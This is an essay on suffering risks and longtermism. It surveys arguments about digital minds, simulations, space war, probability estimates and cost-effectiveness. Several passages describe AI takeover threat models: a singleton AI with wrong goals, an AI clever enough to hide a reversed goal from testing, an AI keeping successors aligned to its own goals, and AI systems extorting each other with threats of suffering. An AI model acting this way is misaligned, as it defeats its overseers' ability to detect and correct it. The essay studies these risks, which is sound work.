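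The workers might have no happiness to offset their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. A superintelligence that wanted obedient workers would find the specific responses useful, but it might have little use for workers who made friends and developed their own interests.

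Bostrom has imagined something similar for uploads, which are computer copies of human brains. If anxious or unhappy uploads were the most productive, competition could fill the economy with them. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor point out that Hanson's prediction holds only if the happiest workers are also the most profitable.

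The step from penalty to pain is doubtful, because a penalty in today's AI systems is a number that changes the program's settings, and nobody knows what would have to be added to make it hurt. Metzinger proposes four necessary conditions for suffering: the system must be conscious, it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own, it must have states that it wants to avoid, and it must be unable to recognise its self-model as only a model, since recognising this would let it distance itself from those states. If all four are necessary, a simple learning program can't suffer. If much less is enough, suffering could be very common in software and very easy to create by mistake.

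The same process could also create happiness by accident. Althaus and Gloor recognise that there could be "happy subroutines", small parts of a larger program that feel pleasure, but they give two reasons for still expecting indifferent processes to do more harm than good. The first is that people who give extra weight to suffering will count the harm more heavily. The second is that human values are complicated, so many more arrangements of matter would contain something we would find terrible than something we value highly. Someone who thinks simple pleasure is good wherever it occurs could reject both reasons, but happiness in one program would still not relieve pain in another.

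Simulations are another possible source of incidental suffering. A powerful AI might predict how people will behave by simulating them in such detail that the simulations are conscious, putting them through various experiences, and then deleting them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". Tomasik adds that an AI could simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to work out where aliens might live, or simulate wars to plan for them. These simulations would contain animals that die soon after birth and soldiers fighting in the wars. Researchers already accept serious harm to laboratory animals in order to learn something.

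This argument is weakest on how detailed the simulations would need to be. Forecasters can predict the weather without tracking every molecule, and an AI may be able to predict a person well without creating a conscious copy of them. More detail also takes more computing power, so an efficient AI would leave out whatever it didn't need. Tomasik thinks an AI would need fine-grained simulations of battles for accuracy, which is plausible for some purposes, but nobody can say whether that much detail would be enough for the simulated fighters to feel anything.

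Entertainment could also cause suffering on a vast scale. Romans watched gladiators fight, and a player of a modern computer game may kill thousands of characters. If future characters could feel, a popular game might have many more victims than players. Designers may have little reason to give characters feelings, since convincing behaviour would probably satisfy most customers. They would be more likely to do so if the easiest way to make characters behave convincingly was to build minds that could feel.

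### Suffering on purpose

Some people want others to suffer, out of sadism, hatred of another group, or a desire for revenge or punishment. Today their victims eventually die, guards and executioners have to be paid and persuaded, and a tyrant can reach only a limited number of people. Technology could remove these limits, because digital victims could be kept alive indefinitely, software could do the guards' work, and one person could control a very large number of minds.

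DiGiovanni and Baumann both cite the systematic cruelty of past dictators as a precedent, and Baumann names Hitler and Stalin. He worries most about people with sadistic, psychopathic or narcissistic traits gaining power. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tortured members for "impure thoughts". They also point out that many people still want criminals to suffer severely. A society with that attitude could impose endless punishment while thinking of itself as just.

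Sotala and Gloor describe a more ordinary way for this to happen. Suppose the first superintelligence gives each living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what goes on inside it. If one person in a million would use theirs to torture others, about 8,000 of the eight billion owners would do so, even though the arrangement sounds fair, even liberal, and nearly everyone would behave decently.

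But this can happen only if nobody interferes. Most people dislike cruelty, and most societies have laws that restrain those who enjoy it. A ban on creating minds in order to hurt them would stop most of the 8,000 if someone could enforce it. Deliberate harm on a vast scale therefore requires either a cruel ruler or a lasting failure to police everyone else.

Threats could lead to deliberate harm even if nobody is cruel. Suppose two powerful AI systems are in conflict and one of them cares about suffering. Like a hostage-taker, the other could threaten to create billions of suffering minds unless it gets its way. It would prefer its opponent to give in, but if the opponent refuses, it may carry out the threat so that others will believe it next time.

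It is unclear how often such threats would end in suffering. Carrying out a failed threat uses up resources and gains nothing except a reputation for following through, and there is little point in threatening an opponent known never to give in. Baumann suggests giving AI systems "surrogate goals", making them also care about something harmless so that anyone who wants to threaten them will threaten that instead. He adds that nobody yet knows how best to prevent s-risks from AI. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI whose only goal is to reduce suffering would be an ideal target for this kind of extortion.

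### War in space

Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that space settlement would lead to catastrophic war, and summarised the argument in the science magazine *Nautilus*. Settlers on different worlds would adapt to different conditions and alter their bodies and brains, until they became separate species that couldn't understand one another. Each would arm itself for protection, and its neighbours would arm themselves too because they couldn't tell whether the weapons were for defence. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can cause a war that neither side wants.

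On Earth, governments stop such spirals between citizens because the police can arrive in time, but in space help would come too late. A call for help from Gliese 581, a star about 20 light years away, would take 20 years to reach us, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 to get there. Torres also doubts that the threat of retaliation would deter attacks. If billions of species might have launched an attack, the victim wouldn't know whom to retaliate against, so striking first could be rational.

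One reply is that distance should make war less likely. *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, a 2018 blog post on Torres's argument, points out that people fight over resources and with neighbours they fear. Colonies hundreds of light years apart would share no resources and rarely communicate, so they would have little to fight about. This argument is convincing for wars of conquest but less so for wars driven by fear, since a colony might still attack a distant neighbour that it believed could destroy it without warning.

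The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes several further objections in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Natural selection produced aggression and territoriality, and beings who design their own minds and descendants might not have these traits. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours, so the argument doesn't apply to a colony on Mars. Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons also seem out of reach, since scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Sun-like stars would release. Torres's argument doesn't depend on such weapons, though, because a weapon that could destroy a planet would be enough to make its inhabitants afraid.

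A more basic problem is that the argument is a better explanation of how settlers might wipe each other out than of how they might suffer on a vast scale. A weapon that kills everyone on a planet also ends their suffering. War leads to an s-risk only if people live in terror for very long periods, or if the fighting leads to torture, threats and revenge. Torres predicts that civilisations would "wallow in perpetual anxiety", but that is much less severe than torture.

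Torres also argues that, even without a war, someone in a universe with so many beings would probably run simulations full of agony. Ćirković objects that this ignores happy simulations, which could outweigh the bad ones. On some moral views they could, but the agony would be just as real. A better objection is that these simulations would be an s-risk only if one person could run an enormous one or a great many people ran smaller ones.

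### Suffering in nature

Nature has already produced suffering on a large scale without anyone intending it. Many animals have far more young than can survive, and most of the young die soon after birth. If life like ours were common on other planets, this could be happening throughout the universe. Metzinger describes evolution on Earth as the first explosion of suffering, and fears that AI will bring a second.

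Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, and he sees little reason to expect a huge new natural source of suffering.

People could also spread wild animals beyond Earth, by terraforming planets (making them habitable) or by sending out capsules of microbes that might one day evolve into animals. Baumann counts the resulting suffering as incidental, because people would cause it while trying to do something else. Some enthusiasts for space settlement regard spreading life as a duty. Tomasik argues that many more planets may be able to support life than already have it, and that sending out small capsules would be much easier than looking after whatever evolved from them.

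Time is the main obstacle to filling other planets with animals. Tomasik expects terraforming to take at least thousands of years, and digital minds as capable as humans to arrive within a few hundred. Since digital minds don't need habitable planets, people might no longer have a reason to terraform by the time they could. Starting with microbes would be even slower, since microbes on Earth took around three billion years to evolve into animals. A planet full of animals would also use only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so it would produce far fewer minds than computers could.

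Technology might instead allow people to reduce suffering in nature. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that the benefit would outweigh the harm, because there may be no such animals, environmentalists would want to leave them alone, and few people would pay for a mission that brought nothing back.

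### Could a superintelligence prevent it?

Many of these dangers exist because no one can enforce rules on everyone. Companies that avoid painful methods lose business to those that don't, and distant colonies can do as they like. Sotala and Gloor therefore think that a superintelligence could prevent suffering as well as cause it. If it became what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker with the final say over the world, it could forbid software that suffers, stop sadists and prevent wars. They think no other way of forming a singleton is likely to succeed soon.

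A singleton with the wrong goals would remove everyone else's power to object. Tomasik considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of a powerful system with a pointless goal. It would need intelligent robots to run its mines and factories, and it would do science, possibly including experiments on beings that can feel. An AI that cared only about humans might treat all other minds the same way. Even a kind AI might accept some suffering to save time. If it took Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost by delaying space settlement literally, it might use settlement robots that suffered rather than wait for a better design.

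Sotala and Gloor also worry about an AI that gets human values almost right. Some Victorians opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought the risk of improper dreams mattered more than the pain. An AI that learned its values from human history could pick up a priority like that and apply it everywhere, for ever. Such an AI might cause more suffering than one that didn't care about people, because it would deliberately fill the universe with minds.

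In the most extreme case, an AI has a complete description of what humans value and, through a small error, pursues the exact opposite. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested never giving an AI such a description, so that it wouldn't know which outcomes people dread most. It is hard to tell how realistic this error is. Most mistakes in a complicated program stop it from working, and a reversed goal should be obvious in testing, unless the system is clever enough to hide it.

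A superintelligence could prevent vast suffering or cause it, depending on its goals, so research on giving AI the right goals should also reduce s-risks. Sotala and Gloor think it would be much easier to build an AI that avoids a terrible future than one that creates the best possible future. They suggest fail-safes, such as a simple, unambitious goal that takes over if the main one fails.

### Will better technology make suffering unnecessary?

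The most hopeful reply to the whole argument is that suffering is inefficient. The software developer Ben West argued in 2017 that people who cause suffering are mostly "not evil, just lazy". He thinks they use factory farms because they are indifferent to the animals and the farms are the cheapest way to get meat. Factory farming would then be easy to abolish, because people would happily switch to something cheaper that didn't hurt animals. Similarly, machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour.

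Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, is a test of this idea. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, recalls sharing a chicken nugget with a friend in 2016, at an estimated cost of $15,000. By March 2025, more than 60 people in Washington could eat a five-course dinner of cultured meatballs and salmon. Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?*, reported that, according to the consultancy Arthur D. Little, the price was approaching that of ordinary meat.

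Yet investment in lab-grown meat has dried up because of high costs, slow regulation, sceptical customers and the difficulty of producing large amounts, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026). Florida has banned the product, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban in the autumn (Protein Report, *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge*, 2026).

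So a painless substitute will replace a painful method only if it is cheaper or better, customers want it, and the law allows it. Cultured meat may still meet all three conditions, but at the 2012 rate, each decade of delay means at least another 680 billion slaughtered animals. A similar delay in a civilisation with 10²⁵ minds could cause more suffering than all the farming in history, even if efficient, painless methods eventually replaced the painful ones.

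The digital equivalent of cultured meat would be a mind that learns from its mistakes without feeling pain. Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", so that a mistake makes them slightly less happy but never miserable. Another approach would be to block any one of Metzinger's four conditions, which would prevent suffering altogether. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) expresses doubt that anything could serve the function of pain without the suffering.

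If painless minds work just as well as minds that feel pain, even a weak preference for kindness should lead people to choose them. But if pain gives even a small advantage, competition will favour it unless a law or agreement prevents that. Nobody knows which is true. Evolution's use of pain suggests that pain is effective, but an engineer can design a mind from scratch, whereas evolution could only modify existing animals.

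More efficient technology doesn't prevent suffering when someone wants the suffering itself. A painless substitute wouldn't serve a torturer, a judge who thinks that a criminal deserves to suffer, or an AI making a threat. It might not serve some researchers either, because an accurate simulation of how people behave in agony might have to contain agony. In all these cases, better technology only makes suffering easier to produce. Even research into preventing suffering carries this danger, because a precise understanding of how suffering works would also help people who wanted to cause it, a point Metzinger credits to the philosopher Magnus Vinding.

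## How likely is suffering on that scale?

Hundreds of people have given numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction. For s-risks there are only a few published estimates, and most of them aren't numerical. *‘S-risks’*, a 2022 profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counted fewer than 50 people worldwide working explicitly on reducing these risks.

Tomasik gives a percentage. 80,000 Hours, DiGiovanni, and Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, only compare s-risks with extinction.

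| Source | Event | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | Humans or their descendants settle space, and this causes more suffering than it reduces (ignoring happiness) | About 70%, if they settle space |
| Daniel | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly more than all suffering on Earth so far | "Not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI |
| 80,000 Hours | An outcome so bad that it is worse than extinction | Very low, and much lower than extinction |
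| DiGiovanni | The worst s-risks | "Much less likely" than extinction |

Tomasik's 70% covers any future in which settlers cause more suffering than they relieve, even if the difference is slight and nearly everyone would call that future wonderful. Someone could therefore accept the 70% and still think an s-risk very unlikely.

Daniel and 80,000 Hours seem to disagree partly because they are talking about different events. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could easily contain vastly more suffering than the past, because it could contain many more individuals. It gives the "very low" rating only to outcomes worse than extinction. Daniel's definition also covers mostly happy futures that many people would prefer to an empty universe.

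Daniel also doesn't say how likely AI is to cause extinction. If the chance were 3%, the median among AI experts in the 2022 tournament, his "not much more unlikely" might mean 1% or 2%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would give a much lower figure. The tournament's forecasts also stop at 2100, while the estimates in the table have no deadline.

### Breaking the question into parts

Carlsmith made the risk from AI easier to argue about by splitting it into premises. The same approach works for an s-risk involving digital minds. The probabilities below are made up for illustration, and each assumes that the conditions listed above it are true.

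| Condition | Sceptic | Moderate | Worried person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers can have minds that suffer | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Someone creates these minds in great numbers | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Many of them suffer severely | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| This goes on for a very long time | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **All four** | **0.03%** | **1%** | **13%** |

The sceptic and the worried person differ by at most a factor of 15 on any single condition, but their totals differ by a factor of more than 400. Most of that gap comes from how many minds suffer and for how long, which are the conditions with the least evidence.

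Splitting a risk into several conditions can make it look too small if people forget that the conditions affect each other. For example, if many digital minds suffer because nobody cares about them, their suffering is also more likely to last, since people who don't care have no reason to stop it.

The table also covers only one kind of s-risk. Suppose there are five separate routes to one, such as careless use of digital workers, cruel simulations, a sadistic ruler, threats between AI systems, and farming on other planets. If each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

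1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* uses this argument. It gives no numerical estimate, but concludes that the combined probability is too high to neglect, because humanity would have to avoid every route to suffering on that scale.

The routes are probably not independent, though. A world government that protected all minds would block most of them at once. If either all of them happened or none did, the total probability would still be only 1%. As the article points out, people could still exploit animals or live under tyranny if digital minds turned out to be impossible, but those routes would need far more space and energy to reach the same scale. Even a long list of routes gives a small total probability if each is extremely unlikely. A hundred routes with a one in a million chance each add up to about 1 in 10,000.

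### Can computers have experiences?

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people on this question in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The survey counted only digital minds that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

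The median answer was a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle. The mean was 86.4%, and the middle half of the answers spanned only 17 percentage points. The median chance that anyone will ever create one was 73%, with the middle half spanning 20 points. The median estimates for when this will happen were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Some respondents lowered their estimates because a catastrophe might end civilisation before anyone built a digital mind. Most s-risks can occur only if civilisation survives, so the relevant probability is the one given survival, which is somewhat higher than 73%.

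However, Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably more likely to take part. The professional forecasters were more doubtful than everyone else, with a median of 15% for a digital mind by 2040, compared with about 50% among both the AI specialists and the digital minds researchers. Seven forecasters are too few to prove much, but superforecasters also gave lower odds of extinction than experts did. Caviola and Saad also cite a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in which AI researchers and the American public both gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. This agreement may mean that the experts don't know much about the question that the public doesn't.

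A common argument that digital minds could have experiences rests on a thought experiment in which electronic parts replace a person's brain piece by piece, each doing the same job as the piece it replaces. The person would keep thinking and talking as before. If experience required living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish during the replacement without changing anything the person thought or said, which many philosophers find hard to believe. Sceptics reply that experience may still depend on biology, or on something that no current theory includes.

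This argument is much stronger for conscious brain simulations than for conscious chatbots. The respondents agreed that brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to have experiences in principle. But they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system, because machine learning gets more investment. So the 90% partly reflects the respondents' views on brain simulations, which companies aren't trying to build.

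Few researchers think there is strong evidence that today's AI systems are conscious. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, writes that current systems matter morally for their own sake only if most mainstream theories are wrong, or if the systems meet the theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious. Yet the median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 4.5% chance that a digital mind would exist by 2025. One worry was that many people would have called today's systems conscious if they had suddenly appeared ten years ago, but don't now because each small advance makes the next one seem ordinary.

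### How many digital minds might there be?

If digital minds are possible, their numbers could grow very quickly. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median respondent expected digital minds to have the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, and of a trillion within ten. The main reason was that the computers used to train the first digital mind could immediately run many copies of it. A minority expected much slower growth, which raised the mean time to reach a trillion to about 500 years, excluding people who answered "never". Assuming a digital mind by 2040 also favours fast growth, because minds created that soon are presumably not very hard to make.

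A trillion suffering minds could be enough for an s-risk if their suffering is compared only with that of humans so far. If the 117 billion people born so far lived 30 years on average, they lived about 3.5 trillion years in total. A trillion minds in constant misery would exceed that total in four years. But if the comparison includes hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering, a trillion minds would have to suffer for far longer.

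A single digital mind might also have more at stake than a person does. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that because electronic circuits are much faster than brains, a digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours.

Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimated how many AI systems there could be with outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. Based on both likely demand and the supply of AI chips, he found that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. These estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and systems with these signs might not feel anything.

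### Would many of them suffer, and would it last?

There is much less evidence about this. Caviola and Saad asked whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall ten years after the first one. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. A fifth of those who answered expected more bad than good.

Optimists thought happy minds might be more productive and easier to sell, and digital minds might be able to edit their own feelings. Pessimists expected developers to care more about usefulness than welfare, and thought training might be unpleasant.

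Twenty per cent is the share of respondents who expected a negative balance, not the probability of an s-risk, and the question covered only the first decade. A positive balance could also include a great deal of misery. If one per cent of a trillion minds suffered, that would be ten billion minds.

The survey had no question about whether such suffering would persist. DiGiovanni gives one reason to think it might. An AI judges its plans by its present goals, so it will tend to make sure its successors share those goals. If an AI with no concern for suffering gained lasting power, its indifference could last for a very long time. But survey respondents described a more hopeful case, in which people create millions of digital minds by accident, realise what they have done, and stop to work out what to do next.

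### Would anyone let it happen?

The most obvious reason to think s-risks are unlikely is that almost nobody wants them. 80,000 Hours points out that living things generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. DiGiovanni adds that most intelligent agents would rather use their resources for something else, and that there is no direct evidence of s-risks.

Daniel agrees that people are very unlikely to create huge numbers of suffering AI systems on purpose, but thinks malice is only a tiny part of the problem, because indifference is enough. Factory farming supports this, since it makes animals suffer even though that isn't its purpose. But while indifference makes an s-risk possible, it doesn't make one likely, because an AI that doesn't care about suffering might also have no use for it.

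This is a problem for Daniel's claim that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI. The claim relies on the fact that s-risks require only technology that people worried about AI already expect. But an AI that wiped out humanity would need only power and a reason to use it, while one that caused an s-risk would also have to create vast numbers of minds and make many of them suffer. An s-risk caused this way must therefore be less likely than an AI takeover. S-risks and AI takeover could be about equally likely overall only if most AIs that took over would create such suffering, or if s-risks could easily happen while humans were still in charge.

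A second reason for optimism is that people have become kinder. DiGiovanni cites longer and healthier lives, rising life satisfaction, and growing concern for groups that earlier generations ignored. If these trends continue, future people may be willing and able to end most suffering.

Farming is the main counterexample. The number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. Population growth explains only part of this, because the number killed per person also rose, from about three to about nine. Richer societies have mostly bought more meat, even though they can afford to treat animals better.

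Still, moral progress has ended some enormous wrongs, including legal slavery, and there are early signs of concern for AI systems. Caviola and Saad note that Anthropic has begun to assess the welfare of its models, even though nobody knows whether they have any. Their respondents expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within a decade of the first one, but also expected the public to badly underestimate how much such minds could suffer. Judging from history, their guess seems about right, since concern does spread, but often long after the harm has begun.

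AI systems might threaten each other with suffering even if they all dislike it. But carrying out a threat would leave both sides worse off, so both would have a reason to reach a deal. DiGiovanni replies that governments also have good reasons to avoid war, yet their negotiations sometimes fail, and the same causes could affect AI systems.

Daniel also warns against trusting the feeling that all this is absurd. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they may underestimate the likelihood of events that have never happened. But a vivid story can make people overestimate a risk, and Daniel's own talk could easily have that effect. It opens with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man speeds up time for a digital copy of a woman, so that she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

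### Why a rare outcome can dominate the total

An s-risk can be very unlikely and still account for nearly all the suffering we should expect. In this invented example, a future much like the present contains one unit of suffering. The s-risk would involve 100,000 units, the same ratio as between the single-star example and today's farms.

| Future | Probability | Suffering | Probability × suffering |
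|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering mostly disappears | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering stays about the same | 89% | 1 | 0.89 |
| An s-risk happens | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The s-risk makes up 99.9% of the expected suffering. Ending all suffering in the ordinary future would reduce the total by 0.89, while lowering the probability of the s-risk from 1% to 0.9% would reduce it by 100. DiGiovanni gives this as a reason to focus on the worst outcomes, provided they have fairly few causes and people today can influence those causes.

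Shiller found a similar pattern when forecasting the number of digital minds. In the median forecast, most of them are companions, personal assistants and game characters. But the average depends mostly on unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers of simulated people and digital office workers, so planning only for the median forecast would neglect the kinds of minds that contribute most to the average.

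This also means that the expected total depends almost entirely on the numbers we know least about. The total would be about 31 units with the sceptic's 0.03% chance of an s-risk, and about 13,000 with the worried person's 13%. If the suffering spread to a thousand stars instead of one, both totals would be roughly a thousand times higher. Better information about the ordinary future would hardly change these totals.

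The result could also change depending on what counts as suffering. Tomasik sees perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would decide that very simple physical processes can suffer. If they can, the universe might already contain vast amounts of suffering, and a future like the present would no longer be a small part of the total.

Critics may suspect that the worry about s-risks is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. *Non-Negligible* discusses resisting such arguments by ignoring extremely small probabilities, although any cut-off seems arbitrary. Daniel replies that the worry comes from scientific theories and evidence about how the world works, not from an arbitrary story about a possible hell.

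The breakdown into conditions helps to test that reply. If the cut-off is one in a million, someone who accepts the moderate's figures for whether digital minds are possible and whether they become numerous can get below it only by giving at least one of the other two conditions less than about a 1 in 600 chance. That is a very confident view about the treatment of minds that nobody has yet built. But someone can easily reject 1 in 600 and still have no good reason to choose 1% over 0.03%.

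## How do the two threats support a focus on the long-term future?

Even if the future is huge, longtermism is true only if people today can change that future in ways they can predict. Most actions don't change it predictably. Someone who gives to a food bank helps people this week, but has no idea what difference the gift will make in the year 3000. If the expected effects of every action faded quickly enough, near-term effects would determine which actions are best, however many people came later. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* calls the idea that expected effects fade in this way the washing-out hypothesis. Greaves and MacAskill accept it for many decisions, but argue that extinction and some other kinds of lock-in are exceptions.

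### Effects that last

On their account, an action's effects won't wash out if four conditions hold:

1. The world could settle into at least two different states, each of which would probably last for an extremely long time.
2. One of these states is much better than the other.
3. The world isn't in either state yet, but could enter one in the foreseeable future.
4. People can change the odds of which one it enters.

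Extinction would be permanent, since humans almost certainly wouldn't evolve again. But saving humanity from one disaster achieves little if another soon kills everyone. Greaves and MacAskill think humanity's expected future is long enough for preventing extinction to matter, though repeated risks over many centuries could shorten it.

Unlike extinction, a world full of suffering lasts only as long as something keeps creating victims. Dictators die and their subjects rebel, but Greaves and MacAskill describe how superintelligent AI could remove both limits. An authoritarian country that built it first might conquer the world, then use an AI police force to stop rebellions and an AI army to prevent coups. Before dying, the leader could hand power to an AI with the same goals, which would never age because it could copy itself indefinitely.

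They don't predict that this world would contain suffering on the scale of an s-risk. But a ruler who wanted grand temples or a lot of research might settle space and create an enormous number of workers, whose lives would depend on the ruler's goals.

Although it is harder to show that suffering would last than that extinction would, the moral argument for preventing lasting suffering needs fewer assumptions. In these AI scenarios a large population exists either way, so the argument doesn't depend on the total view or on the future being good on the whole. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper concludes that reducing the chance of a future with many bad lives is important on "all plausible moral views". Some person-affecting views don't support this conclusion, because they don't allow comparisons between outcomes in which different people exist. Greaves and MacAskill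 consider those views implausible for that reason.

### What could $100 achieve?

Greaves and MacAskill test their argument against one of the best ways to help people now. Distributing bednets to prevent malaria saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table compares this with three ways of reducing existential risk, using three estimates of the expected number of future people.

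| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 lives | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making superintelligent AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The lowest estimate of the expected number of future lives assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years, with no space settlement or digital minds. The middle estimate corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴.

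For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. A hundred dollars is a ten-millionth of a billion, so it lowers the risk by one in a trillion:

10¹⁴ lives × 10⁻¹² = 100 lives

That is 4,000 times as many as bednets save. On the lowest estimate of the future population, AI is the only one of the three that beats bednets, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates. Their 0.1% is cautious compared with the surveys of AI researchers, but the claim about what $1 billion would achieve is only their judgement.

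*Against longtermism* (2020), a reply to an earlier draft, objects that by "fiddling with the numbers" people could use this reasoning to take money from any charitable cause. This objection is fair for the right-hand column, where almost any guess gives a better result than bednets, but less fair for the left-hand column, where AI safety does worse than bednets if the combined estimate is more than 4,000 times too high. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, $100 would save 0.001 lives if the chance of catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion prevented only 0.001% of catastrophes. They call that combination unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious.

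### How long would the difference last?

These calculations take the size of the future as given. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney asks what happens if our influence on the future decays. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that humanity still exists in a thousand years.

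To estimate how much a million dollars could raise humanity's chance of survival, Tarsney supposes that everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years. He reasons that this would surely raise the chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney thinks this estimate is far too low, but he uses it because he wants to test longtermism under unfavourable assumptions.

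Later events could cancel the benefit of humanity surviving the first thousand years. Humanity might die out anyway, or, if it had already died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived those thousand years. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the benefit remains after t years is e^(−rt), and the benefit lasts 1/r years on average.

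Suppose humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life each year. Leaving aside the eventual end of the habitable Earth, the expected benefit is:

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r years of healthy life

The benefit exceeds the 10,000 years from public health only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million. The difference would then have to last over 80 million years on average, which would be hard for a species on one planet to achieve.

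Tarsney's other model assumes that people settle space, spreading in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. In this model, the difference has to last only about 7,400 years on average.

| Average time the difference lasts | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
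|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.01 | 47 million |

*Expected benefit of the existential risk work, as a multiple of the benefit from public health.*

Nobody knows which row or column is right, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities. Even if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space, and then only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the difference lasts a million years or more, the work on existential risk is worth at least 47 times as much as public health.

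But nearly all of that value comes from a very unlikely outcome. The chance that the money makes a difference and both assumptions are true is 2 × 10⁻²⁰, or one in 50 quintillion. Many people think it is fanatical to base a decision on such a small chance. For example, letting a thousand people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion would save a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it would almost certainly save nobody.

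Greaves and MacAskill regard the reliance on very small probabilities as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They reply that the probabilities aren't so small for society as a whole. People wear helmets to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, and they estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. They concede that the case is less clear for one donor giving $10,000, whose chance would be one in ten billion.

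On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million lowers the risk by one in a hundred million, 500,000 times as much as Tarsney assumes. If that whole reduction lasted until the next millennium, the money would do more good than public health spending, even if humanity never left Earth and the difference lasted only about 170 years after that. So whether the case relies on tiny probabilities and space settlement depends mostly on how much the money lowers the risk now.

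Tarsney meant his model to apply to any attempt to make a lasting difference, so it also applies to efforts to prevent suffering. Preventing a world of suffering does good only for as long as that world would have lasted. Tarsney expects changes to values and institutions to be less durable than the effects of preventing extinction, because later generations can undo them or make the same improvements themselves. The argument about s-risks therefore relies heavily on an AI that could prevent its rules from being changed.

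### Can anyone tell which actions will help?

Even if some effects last, people may not know whether those effects are good, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Almost anything people do can affect who is born, so even a trip to the shops could have enormous long-run consequences. But you have no reason to expect better consequences from going than from staying at home. Greaves argued in 2016 that such effects plausibly cancel out when we compare trivial choices.

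Possible good and bad effects don't cancel out so neatly when there are specific reasons to expect both. Faster economic growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner, but it might also bring powerful AI before governments and companies have learned to use it well. Research on AI safety could raise the same difficulty if it made AI more useful and companies deployed it faster. Greaves and MacAskill reply that safety research at least aims to make AI safer, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it's no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

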